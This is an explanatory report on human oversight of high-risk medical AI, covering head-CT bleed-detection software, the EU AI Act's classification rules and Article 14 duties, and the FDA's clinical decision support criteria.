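# Human oversight requirements for high-risk AI in health care

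## What is human oversight of AI, and why do laws require it?

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it may cause harm. In health care, the system might read scans, adjust an insulin dose or help an insurer decide whether to pay for an operation. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight for every system it classes as high-risk. These systems are subject to stricter rules because their failure could harm health, safety or rights.

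Software that checks scans for bleeding inside the skull illustrates the difference between doing a task and overseeing it. A patient with a head injury has a CT scan, which produces a stack of X-ray cross-sections. Within minutes, the software marks any region that looks like blood and gives a probability. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, looks at the same images, decides whether there is a bleed and signs the report that the emergency team acts on. A senior radiologist audits these reports, and a clinical safety officer checks whether the software's accuracy is falling. The reporting radiologist is doing the task and the other two are overseeing it, but she also does some overseeing because she is the first person who could notice that the software has got a scan wrong.

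*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial tools for detecting bleeding inside the skull with radiologists at 67 Moscow hospitals, who could see the software's results but did not have to use them. Of 3,409 scans, 1,101 showed a bleed. The software missed 45 of those and raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists missed 12 and raised 4. A hospital acting on the software alone would have diagnosed bleeding in 293 people who had none. But the software had correctly marked all 12 bleeds the radiologists missed, so human review can also turn a correct result into a wrong one. The study had no group of radiologists working without the software, so it cannot show how much the tools helped them. The experts who settled the correct answers could also see both sets of results, which may have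 influenced their judgments.

### A working definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity" that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. This work is often distributed across an organisation, and it is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

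Oversight is "deliberate" when the hospital gives someone the job and trains them for it. A nurse who happens to spot a wrong flag helps the patient, but that alone isn't oversight. "Distributed" matters because no single person sees enough. A radiologist reading one scan at a time may never realise that the software has begun to miss bleeds on images from a new scanner, but someone looking at the monthly figures might. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a standard, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening can mean correcting one report or shutting the tool down, and it requires someone who can recognise that action is needed and has the power to act.

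Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly ambitious meanings of "effective" oversight. At the first level, a person takes over when the software fails, for example because the patient moved and the scan is too blurred for it to work. At the second, the person detects the software's errors, such as a harmless calcium deposit marked as blood. At the third, the person and the software together do better than either would alone. Based on the Moscow figures, a radiologist who had accepted every correct flag and rejected every false one would have missed nothing, which suggests there is room for such improvement.

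For the head CT tool, Gaube and colleagues spread the work over three layers.

| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | Each scan, with its flags and scores | Ignore or override the output, seek a second opinion, escalate urgently |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly | Have the model retrained, narrow its use, suspend it |
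| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm | Order retraining, restrict use, withdraw certification |

An override, in the first row, is a human decision to reject, change or reverse what the AI system produced.

These people work for different organisations. The AI Act calls the main two the provider and the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. The company that sells the CT software is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that builds its own tool and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

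### Gates and switches

Writers on human oversight usually classify it by where the person stands in relation to a loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common version: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this spatial picture hides what matters, and they propose a causal test instead, which asks whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate, as when software waits for someone's approval before acting. If it would, but the person could have stopped or changed the decision, the person is on the loop and works as a switch, as when software acts unless someone objects within thirty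 seconds.

For the CT tool, whether the radiologist is a gate or a switch depends on the decision. She is a gate for the diagnosis, because no report leaves the department until she signs it. But *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* describes two ways hospitals use this kind of software: as an aid during reading and, in some places, to move urgent cases up the queue. Reordering can make detection much faster. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites one deployment in which the median time to detection of a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. If the software moves scans without her approval, the radiologist is only a switch for the queue. She can pull a scan forward, but if she doesn't, a bleed that the software fails to flag waits its turn.

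Automated insulin delivery is a clearer example of a switch. The device adjusts the dose by default, and the patient oversees it and can override it with a manual dose or turn the automation off.

Baum and Laux conclude that a required signature makes a doctor part of the process but not necessarily an overseer. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the system and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. A doctor who clicks "approve" on every report without looking does not meet that definition. They find the same difference between involvement and oversight in two European laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and on its wording a perfunctory human step might be enough to avoid the restriction. Article 14 of the AI Act, by contrast,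 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system.

Baum and Laux make a conceptual argument. They chose not to survey how others use the words, and they say they are not trying to explain the AI Act's own terms. Their definition fits hospital practice poorly, because the doctor who signs is often the only person able to catch an error before it reaches the patient. Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Laux, list the reporting radiologist as the real-time overseer. The two accounts are consistent only if one person can hold both roles, which both papers allow.

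Someone who both uses a system and oversees it must keep the work moving, and so loses some of the distance needed to judge it. She is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Baum and Laux suggest that the hospital add an independent overseer at another layer, such as the senior radiologist who does the audit, or that designers build the software to show when the reader's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also separates the user of a system from its overseer, and adds that an overseer need not be an expert in the task if she has been trained to detect AI failures. More people could then do the audit, but such training would hardly be enough for overseeing the scan itself, where spotting an error requires reading the image.

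### Before, during and after

Correction can also come at different times. Baum and Laux call it synchronous when a person can step in before the output takes effect, as when a radiologist notices a drowsy patient's scan far down the queue and reads it first. Correction would still be synchronous if a hospital held back a whole day's outputs until somebody had reviewed them, because none of them would have taken effect yet.

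Asynchronous correction comes afterwards, so it helps only later patients. For example, a monthly audit might find that false alarms cluster in patients with calcium deposits, and the team might then have the software adjusted.

In anticipatory correction, people set limits before the system runs. A hospital committee might bar staff from using the CT tool on scans taken after brain surgery, where such software is known to do worse. Baum and Laux count such a limit as correction only if people can revise it after seeing how the system behaves. Otherwise, they consider it part of the system's design. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake, which acts too fast for a driver to correct, though the driver may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. They expect advance limits to matter more as AI systems take longer sequences of actions too quickly for people to follow. That seems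 right, but advance limits don't protect a patient when the system makes a mistake on a case they allow.

### The reasons for requiring it

Human oversight under the AI Act is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the law's other requirements have been applied, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and interpreted them as an attempt to keep the accuracy and consistency of algorithms while having a person provide quality control and consider individual cases.

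Lawmakers seldom specify what a human overseer is supposed to achieve. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine possible purposes for involving a human in an automated decision, and show that a person well suited to one may be useless for another. The four purposes most relevant to patients are catching errors, keeping someone accountable, respecting the people affected and earning public trust.

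The most obvious reason for human oversight is to catch errors. The software may be wrong in general, or it may be right in general and wrong for a particular patient. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Software may also be statistically accurate and still reproduce a bias in its data. In each case, the reviewer must be able to change the result. Having a reviewer does not ensure that errors are caught, however. When Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment fraud, a later audit found that 93 percent of the system's accusations were wrong, and that 44 percent were still wrong in cases a human had reviewed.

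Engineers knew long before modern AI that automated systems are hard to oversee. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the harder part of the job while taking away the practice they need to do it well. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. Staff then took steps that uncovered the core. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes a further irony, typical of some AI-based diagnosis, in which developers build a system to improve on human experts, who then have to supervise it.

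Oversight meant to keep someone answerable has different requirements. A doctor can fairly answer for a conclusion if she had the authority, information and time to reach it herself. But an organisation that only wants someone to blame can use a person with no power. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes responsibility for a result she could not have changed.

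Respect for patients is harder to define. On one view, a person should make any grave decision about another person, because leaving it to a machine treats the patient as an object. Human involvement then has value even if it doesn't change the result. Crootof and colleagues prefer a more modest view, in which the human's value comes from what she does, such as listening to the patient's circumstances or giving reasons the patient can contest. To give honest reasons, she needs insight into how the software reached its answer, but not necessarily the power to change it. The modest view is also easier to write into a rule, since an inspector can check whether a patient received an explanation.

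Trust is another reason to require oversight. People are more likely to trust an AI system when they hear that a human is involved, according to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025). Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate as AI's role in it grew, although the source of the data affected their view far more. The danger is that a human's involvement may increase trust even if the human does nothing. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises companies and agencies for offering "a human in the loop" as reassurance without examining what the human does. Green argues that oversight rules themselves give a "false sense of security", which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and shift the blame to the staff who operate them. He writes about government, though some of the documents he surveyed reach beyond it, and by oversight he means only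 a person's judgment at the moment of a single decision. His objection therefore applies mainly to the radiologist's signature, and much less to the monthly audit or the power to withdraw the tool.

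## Which health AI systems count as high-risk?

The EU's oversight duty applies only to high-risk systems, so a software company or hospital first has to work out whether a system qualifies. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency. US federal law has no equivalent category. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, decides whether software is a medical device based partly on whether a clinician can check the basis for the software's recommendations.

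The fullest guide to the European rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the draft was more than three months late and that even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation. The guidelines still appear to be a draft, since Uuk's (2026) roundup of the law's latest developments on 24 November, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, mentioned no final version. The Commission's examples are therefore provisional, though national regulators will probably start from them.

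### AI in medical devices

The European Commission explains in the draft that a system must meet two conditions to count as high-risk under Article 6(1). The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. Annex I includes the EU's regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood.

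The head CT software is a product in its own right, sold separately for its own medical purpose, and the Medical Device Regulation applies to it directly. Whether it meets the other condition depends on its class under that regulation, which ranges from class I (lowest risk) to class III (highest). According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law, must take part in assessing every device except those in class I that are neither sterile nor used for measuring. Medical AI software above class I is therefore high-risk.

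The AI Act relies on device law to rank medical products by risk. Osborne Clarke points out that the EU is considering new classification rules for medical software, and if lawmakers adopt them, the set of high-risk AI systems will change without any amendment to the AI Act.

It is not entirely clear whether class I software is high-risk. Osborne Clarke write that a company cannot use self-certification "to argue out of high-risk AI status". This seems to conflict with the Commission's two conditions, one of which is that the device needs outside assessment. The Commission treats self-certification as equivalent to outside assessment where a law allows it only if the maker follows official technical standards, as some rules on toys and machinery do. But Osborne Clarke themselves say that the medical device regulations contain no such arrangement. On the Commission's reasoning, class I software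 that its maker may certify alone should be high-risk only if its purpose is on the Annex III list.

Because most medical AI software is a product in its own right, the definition of a safety component matters mainly for AI built into equipment. The Act originally defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. In 2026, EU lawmakers narrowed this definition in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, a component now has a safety function if one of its intended purposes is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. AI used solely to assist users, optimise performance, make a service more efficient or automate something for convenience is not a safety component. A component whose failure would endanger health still counts as one.

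An infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein at a set rate, illustrates which AI components might count. A component that detects air bubbles in the tube has a safety function because it is meant to prevent injury. One that adjusts the flow to waste less of the drug is meant to improve efficiency, but it would also count because a malfunction could cause an overdose. A component that only learns which screen a nurse opens most often would not count.

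The amendment probably changes less than it seems to. The European Commission based its May draft on the old definition, but it already treated a safety function as one that prevents or mitigates risks, and excluded functions that serve only comfort or efficiency. It also interpreted malfunction broadly to include missed detections, false alarms, delays and gradual declines in performance, as long as the danger is more than theoretical.

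### The uses listed in Annex III

Health care is not one of the eight areas in Annex III. The entries that affect patients fall under biometrics and access to essential services. The European Commission says the list is exhaustive, and can change it only through a formal legal act and under conditions set in the AI Act. A hospital system that is neither on the list nor covered by the product rules is therefore not high-risk, even if much depends on it.

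**Emergencies.** This entry covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, send out or prioritise emergency services, or help to triage emergency patients (sort them by urgency). The European Commission counts software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment. A mental health chatbot that assesses how urgently someone in crisis needs help is also high-risk. A tool that analyses queued emergency calls and alerts a human call-taker to those that seem life-threatening is high-risk too, even though the call-taker decides what to do.

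Several systems used for the same patients fall outside the entry. The Commission's examples include software that schedules appointments, estimates healing times to help a hospital plan its beds, identifies patients by biometric data before a procedure, or transcribes emergency calls. Whether the entry covers a system depends on the system's purpose, regardless of the harm it could cause by failing. A transcription tool that turned "can't breathe" into "can't leave" might delay an ambulance, but it would still fall outside the entry because it neither evaluates nor classifies the call. The possible harm would be relevant if the same tool were part of a regulated product.

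Some triage tools are also medical devices, and readers of the draft disagree about which route to high-risk status applies to them. Osborne Clarke say that the product route and Annex III both apply at once. The European Commission says that the product route applies if the tool meets its conditions, and Annex III applies if not, which makes Annex III sound more like a fallback. The tool is high-risk either way, but the difference could affect the timetable, because the duties for Annex III systems start in December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

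**Public health services and benefits.** A system is high-risk if public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use it to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential services or benefits. The European Commission's draft examples include software that allocates scarce hours of home care, software that flags possible fraud in sickness benefit claims, and a system that sorts applications for health care by whether an external body should examine them in depth. In the last example, a case handler decides whether to forward each application, but the Commission regards the software's preliminary assessment as a decisive step towards access to care.

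Small differences in purpose can change whether a system is high-risk. A system that suggests whom to invite for a mammogram is high-risk if it also evaluates who is eligible for screening. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care is outside the entry, provided nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. This condition may be hard to meet in practice, because a clinic with 200 screening appointments and a list of 1,000 people who need one has to choose whom to invite, and the system's output is the obvious basis for that choice.

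**Life and health insurance.** Systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals are high-risk. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that predicts a risk group's yearly medical costs, which the insurer uses to calculate the premium. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as also covering private long-term care insurance. The firm thinks a health prediction tool could fall under this entry if its output will foreseeably reach an insurer's underwriters and its maker has not ruled out that use.

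Claims handling is outside the insurance entry. The Commission reasons that software which verifies a claim or calculates the payment does not assess risk or set a price, even though the outcome may affect what a patient gets from the policy. A model that helps an insurer refuse to pay for a patient's operation may therefore not be high-risk, although the model that sets her premium is. If a public authority used similar software to decide whether she was entitled to the same operation, it would be high-risk under the public services entry. It is hard to see why the risk to the patient would depend on who pays, but the distinction follows from the wording of Annex III, which covers risk assessment and pricing in the insurance entry and eligibility in the public services entry.

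**Biometric categorisation.** Biometric data describe a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or the way they walk. A system is high-risk under this entry if it uses such data to infer a sensitive attribute, such as health, and sorts people by it. The European Commission gives the example of software that records how patients walk, infers their state of health and assigns them to the early or advanced stage of a disease. Software that estimates only age from biometric data is outside the entry, because age is not a sensitive attribute.

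This entry could cover much more medical software than its name suggests. Osborne Clarke say the draft also treats heartbeats, eye movements and electrical recordings of the heart and brain as biometric data. On that reading, software that stages heart disease from a heart recording would be doing biometric categorisation. Much of this software would already be high-risk as a medical device, so the wide reading matters most for tools that are not medical devices or that don't need assessment by a notified body.

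A neighbouring entry covers emotion recognition. A smartwatch that infers sadness from its owner's voice and heart rate is high-risk. Pain and fatigue, however, count as physical states, so software that detects only those does not count as emotion recognition.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid high-risk status if it meets any one of four conditions, which the European Commission interprets narrowly:

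- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, without changing the substance.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing or searching.

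The provider makes this judgment and does not have to show separately that the system is harmless, so a system that meets a condition may still pose some risk. The exemption does not cover AI that is high-risk under the product route, or any system that profiles people, meaning that it processes personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, including their health. This excludes much medical AI, because software that predicts how ill someone is or will become can hardly avoid evaluating their health.

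The examples of exempt systems do clerical work. The European Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a case handler deciding on healthcare benefits, because it only summarises and the handler must review the relevant information before deciding. It would also exempt a chatbot that tells the handler an applicant's age. But if the chatbot answers legal questions about the applicant's entitlement, it is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision. A display that shows the commander at an accident scene the casualties' locations and body temperatures may be exempt, as long as it does not rank them for treatment.

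The European Commission treats several components as one system if they work together towards a listed use and materially influence decisions about individuals, so companies cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts. The same rule applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions. For example, a summariser that might be exempt on its own would lose that exemption if it passed its summaries to a second program for scoring.

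### The American test

The FDA places medical devices in class I, II or III according to risk, with stricter controls for higher classes. These classes apply only to software that legally counts as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care, from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version, describes the limits of that exclusion.

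Software must meet four criteria to qualify. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), sets out the rule on images and signals, and Haynes Boone, in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the other three:

1. The software is not meant to take in or analyse medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostic devices, or patterns and signals that other measuring equipment has captured.
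2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
3. It is intended to support a health professional, or give her recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them for a decision about an individual patient.

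The CT software fails the first criterion because it analyses images, so it is a device even if it explains every flag perfectly and a radiologist checks each one. A program that compares a patient's written record with published treatment guidelines and shows the doctor several options, with reasons, has a good chance of meeting all four criteria.

The January 2026 guidance made it easier for software to recommend a single course of action without being regulated as a device. Previously, software outside device regulation could provide only a list of treatment recommendations, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. If a patient's allergies left one suitable antibiotic, a program that named only that drug risked being regulated as a device. Now the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This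 is enforcement discretion, as the law firm Frier Levitt explains, and it gives developers less security than a statutory exclusion would. The FDA has also not explained how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one, according to an article in the National Law Review.

The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions is more confusing. Its 2022 guidance said that software meeting the third criterion must not be "intended to support time-critical decision-making", but the FDA deleted this condition in 2026. Hardian Health, in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, argues that many people wrongly think the deletion lets urgent uses avoid device regulation, since several of the FDA's new examples still treat them as devices. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, in *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, also concludes that such software remains regulated. The National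 Law Review article finds that the old rule still appears in at least one passage of the 2026 guidance, and suggests that this could be an oversight.

Their reading fits the purpose of the fourth criterion better. Arnall Golden Gregory reports that the FDA is concerned about automation bias, especially when time is short. A doctor with two minutes to decide may see the software's reasons but have no time to weigh them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) also describes the FDA's stronger preference for making those reasons usable by showing what matters to the decision without overloading the reader.

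### What a clinician's review changes

A provider cannot take an AI system out of the EU's high-risk class by adding human oversight, which the law requires once a system is high-risk. The European Commission explains that classification under Annex III depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The product route leads to the same result, because neither of its two conditions mentions a clinician. In the United States, by contrast, if software that recommends treatments lets a doctor see the reasons for each recommendation and accept or reject it, that feature could help take the software out of device regulation.

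The European rule closes the loophole that Baum and Laux found in the EU's privacy law, where a perfunctory human step might be enough. But a company gains nothing at the European classification stage by making its software easier to check. The American rule does reward that work. Its weakness is that the fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to allow. A developer can meet it with a clear explanation that busy doctors never open, which leaves the software outside device regulation even though nobody is reviewing its recommendations.

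The contrast is less sharp at the edges of the European list. A provider may cite human involvement as evidence that a system's task is narrow or preparatory. In the Commission's example of the medical-report summariser, the system is exempt partly because the case handler must review the information. But adding a reviewer does not exempt a system that evaluates patients.

Software that meets the American criteria falls outside the device rules, whereas high-risk status in Europe adds requirements to those already in device law. The same treatment-recommendation program could need no FDA review but still need assessment by a notified body in Europe.

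### Six systems under both regimes

| System | EU AI Act | US device law |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | High-risk if its device class requires a notified body | Very probably a device, because the decision is urgent |
| Emergency department queue tool | High-risk under Annex III | Probably a device if it ranks patients by medical urgency |
| Appointment scheduler | Not high-risk | Not a device |
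| Insurer's pricing model | High-risk under Annex III | Not a device |
| Gait-based disease staging | High-risk under Annex III, and possibly as a device too | Probably a device, because it analyses a pattern or signal |
| General chatbot asked about symptoms | Depends on the purpose its provider gives it | Unsettled, and depends on intended use |

A sepsis alert monitors a patient's vital signs and test results for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is perhaps the most dangerous of the six to get wrong, but Annex III does not list it. An alert about someone already on a ward is not emergency triage, so its status in Europe depends on device law. An alert built into a bedside monitor would also be a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent harm. In the United States, a version that relied on ordinary entries in the patient's record might meet the first criterion,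 and it could display the basis for its alerts clearly enough to meet the fourth. But the urgency of the decision would probably still make it a device.

The emergency department tool is the easiest to classify in Europe because the European Commission names it in the draft. In the United States, its classification depends on what it does. If it orders patients by arrival time, it is closer to administration than to medicine. If it combines symptoms and vital signs into an urgency score for a nurse, it supports a time-critical decision.

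Appointment scheduling is administrative under both regimes. The Commission excludes it from the emergency entry partly because it does not concern life-threatening emergencies, and the Cures Act excludes software for a health facility's administrative support from the definition of a device. But a scheduling system in the EU could become high-risk if a public authority used it to decide who gets scarce care first. The Cures Act's administrative exclusion also covers software that determines eligibility for health benefits, which the EU treats as high-risk when public authorities use it. The insurer's pricing model is likewise high-risk in the EU but outside the FDA's device rules, because device law covers products that diagnose, treat or prevent disease, while the AI Act also protects people's access to services.

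Gait-based staging is high-risk in the EU even if a neurologist confirms every result. It does not qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption, because inferring a patient's stage of disease from her personal data is profiling. In the United States, it would probably fail the first criterion, and the neurologist's review would not change that.

The chatbot is the hardest to classify. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the one its provider specifies in instructions, technical documents and sales materials. A general assistant that its provider does not offer for medical use would therefore normally fall outside both European routes to high-risk status, even if thousands of people ask it about chest pain. Yet Osborne Clarke read the draft as treating a foreseeable use as part of the intended purpose unless the provider has explicitly excluded it in its documents, advertising and terms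 of service. Questions about symptoms are foreseeable, so on this reading the classification depends largely on whether the provider has excluded them. The same chatbot would be high-risk if its provider advertised it for mental health crises.

In the United States, the decision support exclusion would not cover a chatbot that advises patients, because its third criterion refers to health professionals. The FDA confirms that its digital health policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers, and the training organisation CITI Program describes decision support for them as "generally device territory". A chatbot is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Frier Levitt notes that the 2026 guidance does not directly address medical chatbots.

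## What does the EU AI Act require of makers and hospitals?

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that makes a high-risk system and the hospital that uses it. Under Articles 13 and 14, the company must build the system so that people can oversee it, and give the hospital instructions for doing so. Under Article 26, the hospital must choose suitable people to oversee the system and give them authority to act. None of these articles requires a person to approve each result of a medical AI system before it takes effect, so the overseer can either approve results first or just have the power to stop the system. These duties do not apply yet, and a proposed reform of medical device law could exempt most medical AI from them.

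### Article 14 and the CT tool

Article 14 has five paragraphs, which the European Commission publishes with the 2026 amendments. The first requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. For example, a company could not sell head CT software that returned only a probability, with no mark on the image, and leave the hospital to work out how to check the result.

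Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to reduce risks, including those from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A company might sell the CT software as an aid to a radiologist's own reading, but a tired radiologist could start treating unflagged scans as normal. The company can foresee this, so its oversight measures have to address it.

Under the third paragraph, the measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Software that reorders the queue by itself therefore needs stronger measures than software that only marks images. The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For example, the product could show a warning instead of a score when a scan is too blurred, and the hospital could carry out a monthly audit.

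The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do.

The first, in point (a), is to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor it for anomalies. The CT software could warn the radiologist when a patient has had brain surgery and chart how often it flags scans from each scanner. If one scanner's rate fell from 12 percent to 4 percent in a month and the patients had not changed, the safety officer would know to investigate.

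Under point (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. To help with this, the software could hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded her own first impression, and the hospital could show staff old cases in which a colleague accepted a false flag.

Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. In the Moscow study, 78 percent of the software's flags were correct, but almost a third of the scans showed a bleed. In a department where only 5 percent of scans showed a bleed, about 28 percent of flags would be correct, even if the software were just as good at telling scans with a bleed from scans without one. A radiologist there who relied on the Moscow figure would trust each flag far too much, so the provider needs to explain how the figure depends on the patients.

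Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide in any situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For the CT tool, this means the radiologist can dismiss a flag without a manager's permission and restore a scan to its earlier place in the queue.

Point (e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". Simply switching off the CT software could be dangerous, because a radiologist who did not know it was off might mistake an unmarked scan for one the software had cleared. A safe halt would return the queue to its usual order and show on every screen that the software was off.

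The article's fifth paragraph contains its only rule on how many people must check a result. The rule applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera from a distance, and requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A hospital that used such cameras to find a missing patient with dementia would probably need two people to confirm the match. It would not need a second reader for a possible brain haemorrhage, though it could choose to have one.

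### How the maker and the hospital divide the work

The provider informs the hospital through the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider measured, any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and the oversight measures. For the CT software, that would include the rates of missed bleeds and false alarms, the effect of thicker image slices, and the settings for which a local check is advisable. The instructions must also describe any later software changes that the provider had already planned at the initial conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets EU requirements before sale.

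The provider must give the system's performance for specific groups of patients only "when appropriate". A hospital that mostly treats people over 80 would want the figure for that age group, because the system could perform worse for them than it does on average.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the hospital's duties. The hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A radiologist already has the competence to read a head scan, but she would still need training in how the software fails. Authority means that she can reject the software's output and that somebody on duty can suspend it. The Act does not define support, but it presumably has to include enough time to look at the images.

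The hospital must also monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think that using the software as instructed may endanger patients, it must suspend its use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. Three missed bleeds in the week after a new scanner is installed might give it such a reason. After a serious incident, the hospital must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure they suit the system's purpose, which could include checking that a new scanning protocol still produces images the software can handle.

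A deployer must tell patients when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty would cover emergency department software that places patients in a queue, but not the CT software if that is high-risk only as a medical device, even though an error by the CT software could be just as serious.

Article 26 lets the hospital organise its own staff and resources, but only to carry out the measures that the provider has specified. If the instructions require a radiologist to review every flagged scan within 15 minutes, the hospital can decide who does it and from where, but it must have someone available to do it at night too.

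This arrangement gives the provider a reason to shift oversight work to the hospital. Adding a sentence to the manual that tells a qualified radiologist to review all results is much cheaper than redesigning a screen, and the third paragraph of Article 14 permits measures that only the hospital carries out. The fourth paragraph limits this tactic by requiring that the radiologist be able to interpret a score correctly, which she cannot do if the software gives her nothing to interpret it with. The hospital cannot easily make up for a missing feature. If the software does not record overrides, for instance, the hospital's safety officer will struggle to see that they cluster around one scanner.

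The training duty in Article 26 is separate from the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which lawmakers have softened. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 does not apply until 2028, so until then this weaker literacy rule, which already applies, is the AI Act's only training duty for a hospital using the CT software.

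### How effective is effective enough?

Article 14 contains no measure of how effective human oversight is. If radiologists at one hospital caught nine out of ten of the software's errors and those at another caught only three, an inspector could not tell from the article whether the second hospital's software was unlawful. Article 13 requires a provider to report how accurate its software is, but not how accurate radiologists are when they use it, which would show whether the oversight works.

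The rest of the Act partly makes up for this. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, explains that providers must implement and verify oversight as one of the controls in their risk management, and that the technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures. A notified body could therefore ask for evidence, such as a trial in which radiologists read scans with deliberately wrong flags, but it would have no legal pass mark for the results.

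Paperwork may take the place of such evidence. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four engineers and researchers with backgrounds in AI sorted by type. Only a minority dealt directly with risks specific to AI, while most called for a process or a document. The raters were not lawyers, and the count covers all seven articles, so it reveals little about Article 14 in particular. A process can also make a product safer, but a company could satisfy many of these requirements without ever watching a radiologist use its software.

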